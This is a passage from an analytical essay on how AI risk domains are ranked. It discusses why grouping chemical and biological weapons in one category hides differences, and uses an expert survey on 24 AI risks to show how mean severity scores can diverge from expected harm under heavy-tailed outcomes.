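Some researchers want companies to estimate the risk directly. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposes that assessors place each risk in a band for likelihood and a band for severity, with each band covering, for example, a factor of ten. This method estimates absolute risk, so to find the added harm, assessors would also have to estimate the risk without AI and subtract it. Wide bands make the difference hard to detect. If a domain is equally likely to lie anywhere in a tenfold band on a logarithmic scale, doubling its event rate moves it into the next band only about 30% of the time, and the subtraction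 shows no added harm in the other 70% of cases.

### What a joint chemical and biological category hides

Anthropic's thresholds, like OpenAI's categories, put chemical and biological weapons together. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as published in July 2025, adds radiological and nuclear weapons to the same group. The code covers both AI that lowers the barriers to an attack and AI that increases its impact. This comes close to separating how often attacks happen from how severe they are, but only for the group as a whole.

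Two models could get the same CB-1 label for very different reasons. Suppose one doubles the rate of non-state chemical attacks and gives no help with biology, while the other does the reverse. The chemical model adds 31 deaths a year, based on the historical average of 31. The biological model adds 2,000, about 65 times as many, based on Righetti's baseline of 2,000. The worst-case gap is even wider, since a single chemical release probably can't kill more than 100,000 people.

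A category that combines chemical and biological weapons can also hide a lack of evidence about the chemical ones. Hong and colleagues' trial, the forecasts of epidemics and Righetti's model all concern biology, so they can't show how much AI adds to chemical misuse. MCNAIR, which reviewed Anthropic's judgement on Claude Mythos 5.1, says the newest automated test for CB-2 that it knows of is a task in designing RNA, a biological molecule. A model's score on that task is poor evidence about new chemical weapons, although the CB-2 threshold covers them too.

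There are practical reasons to keep biological and chemical weapons in one category. The same person might ask a model about either, and the same filters can block both requests. But screening orders for synthetic DNA does nothing to stop a chemical attack. A company could keep a single set of filters and still report the two capabilities separately, estimating for each how much AI raises the event rate and the severity.

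## Do expert ratings of AI risks give the same order under both rules?

Company thresholds sort AI models by what they can do, but don't rank the risk domains. Expert ratings can provide a ranking. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, published in June 2026, Alexander Saeri and colleagues collected ratings from 272 AI experts in 37 countries. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. 214 people completed all three rounds, which ran from September to November 2025.

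The survey covers 24 risks, from weapons and cyberattacks to job losses and environmental harm. For each risk in their own field, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of severity. The points showed how likely they thought each level was between 2025 and 2030 if governments and organizations took no further measures against AI risks.

| Level | Score | Deaths | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|---|
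| Negligible | 1 | none | below $10,000 |
| Minor | 2 | none | $10,000 to $1 million |
| Substantial | 3 | 1 to 99 | $1 million to $100 million |
| Severe | 4 | up to 1 million | $100 million to $10 billion |
| Catastrophic | 5 | more than 1 million | $100 billion to more than $10 trillion |

The ratings give two orders, one by mean severity (the average score weighted by the points) and one by the chance of catastrophe (the share of points on the top level). The chance of catastrophe is a threshold type of worst-case measure. Mean severity looks like expected harm, and Saeri and colleagues cite ISO 31000, a risk-management standard that advises ranking risks by impact weighted by likelihood.

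### Two orders for the top five

These are the five risks with the highest mean severity. The last column, calculated from the two published figures, is the average score of the non-catastrophic outcomes.

| Risk | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe | 95% interval | Mean severity of other outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9% to 26.4% | 3.08 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1% to 27.5% | 3.09 |
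| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0% to 21.6% | 3.19 |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1% to 24.8% | 3.13 |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9% to 18.1% | 3.21 |

Dangerous capabilities are AI abilities, such as deception or weapons design, that could lead to mass harm through misuse, accident or the system's own aims. Competitive dynamics are races between developers or states that lead them to release unsafe systems.

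The three risks that tie for first place on mean severity differ by up to five percentage points on the chance of catastrophe, where power centralization moves ahead of competitive dynamics. False information falls furthest, from fifth on mean severity to eighth or lower on the chance of catastrophe. It ranks below the other four risks in the table, AI misalignment (systems that pursue goals in conflict with human ones) at about 17%, governance failure at 14%, and environmental harm at 17%. The environmental figure comes from the trade publication PPC Land, and if it is wrong, false information could rank seventh.

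The last column shows how false information keeps its place on mean severity. Without the catastrophic outcomes, the five risks rank in the reverse of their order by chance of catastrophe. This is mostly arithmetic, because when totals are nearly equal, a risk that gets more of its total from the top of the scale must get less from the rest. Still, more weight on mid-scale outcomes can make up for a smaller chance of catastrophe.

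Five risks chosen for their high mean severity can't show how well the two orders match across all 24. The two orders probably match better over the whole list, because the chance of catastrophe is part of each risk's mean severity.

The intervals are also wide, and all five include every figure between 16.9% and 18.1%. Even so, if we treat the groups of raters as independent, the gap between dangerous capabilities and false information is about 2.6 standard errors, which is unlikely to be chance. The gap between dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics is only 1.4 standard errors. The differences in mean severity are tiny, and moving five of the 100 points up by one level would lift false information from fifth place to a tie for first. All this concerns only how much the answers would vary with a different panel, not whether the experts are right, since they could agree closely and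 still be wrong.

### Why mean severity is not expected harm

*Severity × Likelihood*, a chart from MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the survey, comes with a worked example. A risk has 20 points on negligible, 30 on minor, 30 on substantial, 15 on severe and 5 on catastrophic, so its mean severity is 2.55. The catastrophic outcomes contribute 0.25 of that, or about a tenth.

Now suppose a substantial outcome kills 10 people, a severe one 10,000 and a catastrophic one 10 million. The same points then imply about 501,500 expected deaths, 99.7% of them from catastrophic outcomes.

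The difference arises because each step on the scale adds one to the score but multiplies the harm. For money, the upper limits of the first four levels are $10,000, $1 million, $100 million and $10 billion, so each is a hundred times the one before. The score is therefore roughly a logarithm of the harm. The average score reflects a typical outcome, and a small chance of an enormous loss barely changes it.

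Suppose dangerous capabilities could cause only financial losses. If we place each severity level at the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale, a mean severity of 3.49 corresponds to a loss of about $95 million. But a 21.5% chance of losing at least $100 billion is an expected loss of at least $21.5 billion, more than 200 times as much.

Two risks with the same mean severity can therefore differ greatly in expected harm. A risk with half its points on substantial and half on severe has a mean of 3.5, as does a risk with 75 points on substantial and 25 on catastrophic. With the death tolls above, the first has about 5,000 expected deaths and the second 2.5 million.

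The average score treats an increase from 10,000 deaths to 10 million as no worse than an increase from 10 to 10,000. Someone could defend that as a value judgement, but few people would accept it, and it contradicts the rule of counting every death equally, on which expected harm depends.

The chart's other axis shows the chance that harm is at least substantial, a level that a single death is enough to reach. This is also a threshold measure, but its threshold is so low that an accident with one victim counts the same as a pandemic.

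### From points to deaths

Since the scale gives ranges of deaths, we can try to convert a rating into expected deaths. Dangerous capabilities has 21.5 points on the catastrophic level, and we assume it has another 30 on severe. The published mean allows anything from about 6 to 54 on severe, but the choice makes almost no difference under either assumption below. The result depends mainly on where the outcomes lie within the two levels.

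| Assumption | Average severe outcome, deaths | Average catastrophic outcome, deaths | Expected deaths, five years | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every outcome is at the bottom of its level | 100 | 1 million | 215,000 | 43,000 |
| Outcomes follow a power law, exponent 0.6, cap eight billion | 5,800 | 90 million | 19 million | 3.9 million |

The second result is about 90 times the first, although both use the same expert ratings. Recorded epidemics from 1485 to 2000 killed about 270,000 people a year, so the same rating could put dangerous capabilities well below natural epidemics or far above them. An exponent of 1.4 would give about 150,000 deaths a year, closer to the lower figure.

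In both rows, expected deaths are nearly equal to the chance of catastrophe times the average size of a catastrophe. If every risk had the same tail beyond one million deaths, ranking by expected deaths would give the same order as ranking by the chance of catastrophe, and the two rules would agree. But false information would have as many expected deaths as dangerous capabilities if its catastrophes were only 1.7 times as deadly on average, and the average size of a catastrophe differs by far more than that between the table's two assumptions. So the ratings can't establish which of the top five risks has the highest expected death toll, which seems to me a more serious problem than the overlapping intervals.

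### What counts as a catastrophe

The conversion also treats every catastrophic point as a prediction of deaths, which the experts didn't intend. Their scale covered ten kinds of harm, including damage to infrastructure, civil rights, democracy and privacy. MIT FutureTech told them to use the highest level that applied if several kinds of harm were possible. An expert could therefore call an outcome catastrophic because of a million deaths, a loss of $100 billion or a worldwide collapse of trust.

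These are not equally bad. Equating $100 billion with a million deaths values a life at $100,000, about a hundredth of the value that US agencies use. Saeri and colleagues recognize that the levels may not match across kinds of harm, and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million. The catastrophic points for false information may mainly reflect lost trust and those for weapons mainly deaths, but the single percentage doesn't distinguish them.

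The question also did not specify whether the harm had to come from one event. It asked how likely a risk was to cause each level of harm over five years. At least one expert added up losses over time. In a comment on discrimination, this expert considered total deaths over the five years and yearly losses from biased decisions about jobs, insurance and loans.

On that reading, small harms can add up to a catastrophe. Anterola and colleagues estimate $67.9 billion a year in added cyber harm, or about $340 billion over five years, which is well above the threshold even if no single attack is large. The chance of catastrophe then depends on total harm rather than on the worst single event, so fraud could score highly even though no single case could reach the threshold.

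The categories prevent a direct test of the argument about pandemics. "Weapons and cyberattacks" includes malware, explosives, autonomous weapons, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so the comparisons that matter most here, between biological misuse and chemical or cyber misuse, fall within one row of the table. That row also overlaps with the one for dangerous capabilities, because an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could belong to either. The nearly equal chances of 21.5% and 21.0% may partly reflect the same imagined disasters. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) reports the researchers' warning against combining the 24 chances into one figure.

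Different experts rated different risks. Only 34 claimed expertise in environmental harm, compared with 163 in the lack of transparency of AI systems, and specialists may be especially worried about their own subject. In a separate question, all the experts could choose up to three risks that concerned them most, and this gave yet another order. Weapons and cyberattacks were the most common choice, picked by 26.8%. Overreliance on AI came eighth, although it was 20th on mean severity.

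The ratings also concern harm from AI, which experts may not have separated from harm that would happen anyway. Vasco Grilo raised this in a comment on *Prioritizing Risks from AI*, a forum post by Slattery (2026), one of the survey's organizers. He wondered how much the probabilities would change if they covered all sources of risk. If they hardly changed, he suggested, AI might just have become associated with risks it hadn't increased. His concern is reasonable for inequality or competition between states, but the survey can't settle it because it has no ratings for a world without AI.

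### How to test a ranking

Anyone ranking domains can avoid many of these problems by asking for numbers in natural units, such as deaths or dollars. The question should specify whether it covers a single event or a total, and whether it counts all harm or only the harm that AI adds. If the ranking combines deaths with money, it should include the monetary value assigned to a life, so that readers can try a different one.

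The event rate and the tail need separate questions. An expert could estimate how many events per decade will kill at least 1,000 people, and then how many in a hundred such events would kill at least 10,000, one million or 100 million. Any two points on the curve imply an exponent. If p₁ is the chance of exceeding x₁ deaths and p₂ the chance of exceeding a larger number x₂, then

α = log(p₁/p₂) / log(x₂/x₁)

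If a quarter of the events that kill at least a million people kill at least ten million, for example, α is about 0.6. An expert whose answers imply that α rises with event size expects the tail to fall faster than a power law.

Splitting the top level is especially important because it may contain most of the expected deaths. For most purposes, it would be enough to use bands of one to ten million deaths, ten to 100 million, 100 million to a billion, and more than a billion.

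A rough calculation shows what the extra bands could add. Saeri and colleagues mention tournaments in which forecasters gave probabilities of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030 for much larger catastrophes, with a threshold of 800 million deaths in one of them. Comparing those figures with the 21.5% chance of passing one million gives an exponent between about 0.6 and 1.15, a range that again includes 1. This isn't a serious estimate, since the forecasters were different people answering a different question, and many of the catastrophes the experts had in mind may not involve deaths. But asking the same experts one more question would have shown whether their own beliefs imply an exponent above or below 1.

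The next step is to calculate expected harm for each expert's answers separately, then average the results. Averaging the exponents first would understate the heavy tails. In the earlier example, using a middle exponent of 1 gave a mean more than forty times too low.

Then the analyst should vary the exponent and the cap, and see which domains change rank. An example with three imaginary domains counts only events that kill at least 1,000 people. X has one such event per century and an uncertain cap. Y has one every two years and a cap of 20,000 deaths, and Z has one every twenty years and a cap of 10,000.

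| Exponent | Cap for X | Expected deaths per year, X | Y | Z | Order on expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 8 billion | 14,400 | 3,400 | 240 | X, Y, Z |
| 0.6 | 100 million | 2,500 | 3,400 | 240 | Y, X, Z |
| 1 | 8 billion | 169 | 2,000 | 165 | Y, X, Z |
| 1.4 | 8 billion | 35 | 1,370 | 125 | Y, Z, X |

The order on the maximum is X, Y, Z in every row, so the two rules give the same full order only in the first. Y stays ahead of Z on both rules whatever we assume, while X can come first or last on expected harm. An honest ranking would publish both orders and mark X as the domain that changes place, with the assumptions that move it. (A fuller test would also let each domain have its own exponent, and vary the event rates.)

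The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which organized the survey, already does part of this in *Severity Rankings*, an online version of the results. It shows the chance of catastrophe by default and lets readers switch to mean severity or to all five levels. Both alternatives still have the scale's problems, but readers can see the effect of changing the measure.

Hardly anyone has good grounds for estimating how often an attack that killed ten million people would go on to kill 100 million, and none of this changes that. We can find out, though, which places in the ranking depend on such guesses. We can rank Y above Z without guessing about the extremes, but placing X requires a guess.

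### Where would effort do the most good?

Even a ranking that passes this test could be a poor guide to spending. Nordhaus's unstoppable asteroids were an extreme case of harm that effort can't reduce. Magnus Vinding makes a more general argument in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *On fat-tailed distributions and s-risks*. S-risks are risks of suffering on an enormous scale. He is responding to the suggestion that, because wars and natural disasters follow power laws, people who want to reduce future suffering should concentrate on a few rare scenarios.

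He argues that a small share of the possibilities can still contain many different things. In a well-known collection of American English texts, 135 words, only 0.27% of the vocabulary, make up half of all the words used. A programme that addressed 135 separate sources of harm would still be broad. Similarly, the worst 1% of AI disasters might have many causes, and different measures might prevent them.

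His main point is that a broad strategy can prevent more harm in total than a narrow one, even if it does less about the very worst cases. Suppose that one domain causes 90,000 expected deaths a year, 90% of the total, and ten others cause 1,000 each. A programme that removes 1% of the harm in the largest domain saves 900 lives a year. A programme that removes only 0.5% there, but 10% in each of the others, saves 1,450.

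Vinding thinks broad strategies are plausible, though he doesn't claim they are always best, because each problem may have a few cheap remedies that nobody has tried and because some actions help with many problems at once. Saeri and colleagues give examples of such actions for AI. Filtering a model's inputs or protecting it from theft could reduce several risks together, because people could misuse the same model for cyberattacks, disinformation and weapons.

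Another of his reasons is uncertainty. If we speculate about which source of suffering is worst, we may well be wrong, and a narrow programme would then spend most of its money on the wrong problem. He adds that people tend to settle on the most plausible hypothesis and neglect the others. This concern applies strongly to domains like X, whose rank depends on an assumed cap.

The survey provides a little evidence that effort can reduce one risk more than another that is equally harmful. The experts rated each risk again, assuming that governments and organizations made cost-effective efforts to reduce it. Competitive dynamics and environmental harm both started with a chance of catastrophe of about 17%. With those efforts, the chance fell to 7% for competitive dynamics but only to 12% for environmental harm. Saeri and colleagues warn that the largest falls may occur because some risks start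 higher, but that can't explain the difference between two risks that started at the same level. The evidence is still weak, because the experts imagined their own policies and nobody asked what the policies would cost.

The objection is correct, but it weakens as expected harms become more unequal. The inequality in Vinding's examples is fairly mild. In his figures for American wealth, the richest 1% own 35% of the total, which corresponds to a power law with an exponent of about 1.3, close to the exponent for terrorist attacks. In the earlier example with an exponent of 0.6, the worst 1% of events accounted for 95% of the mean. A strategy that did little about those events would have to be extremely effective against other harms, and those harms would have to be large enough to make up the difference. For example, preventing every death from chemical releases and attacks would save fewer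 lives than cutting recorded epidemic deaths by half a percent.
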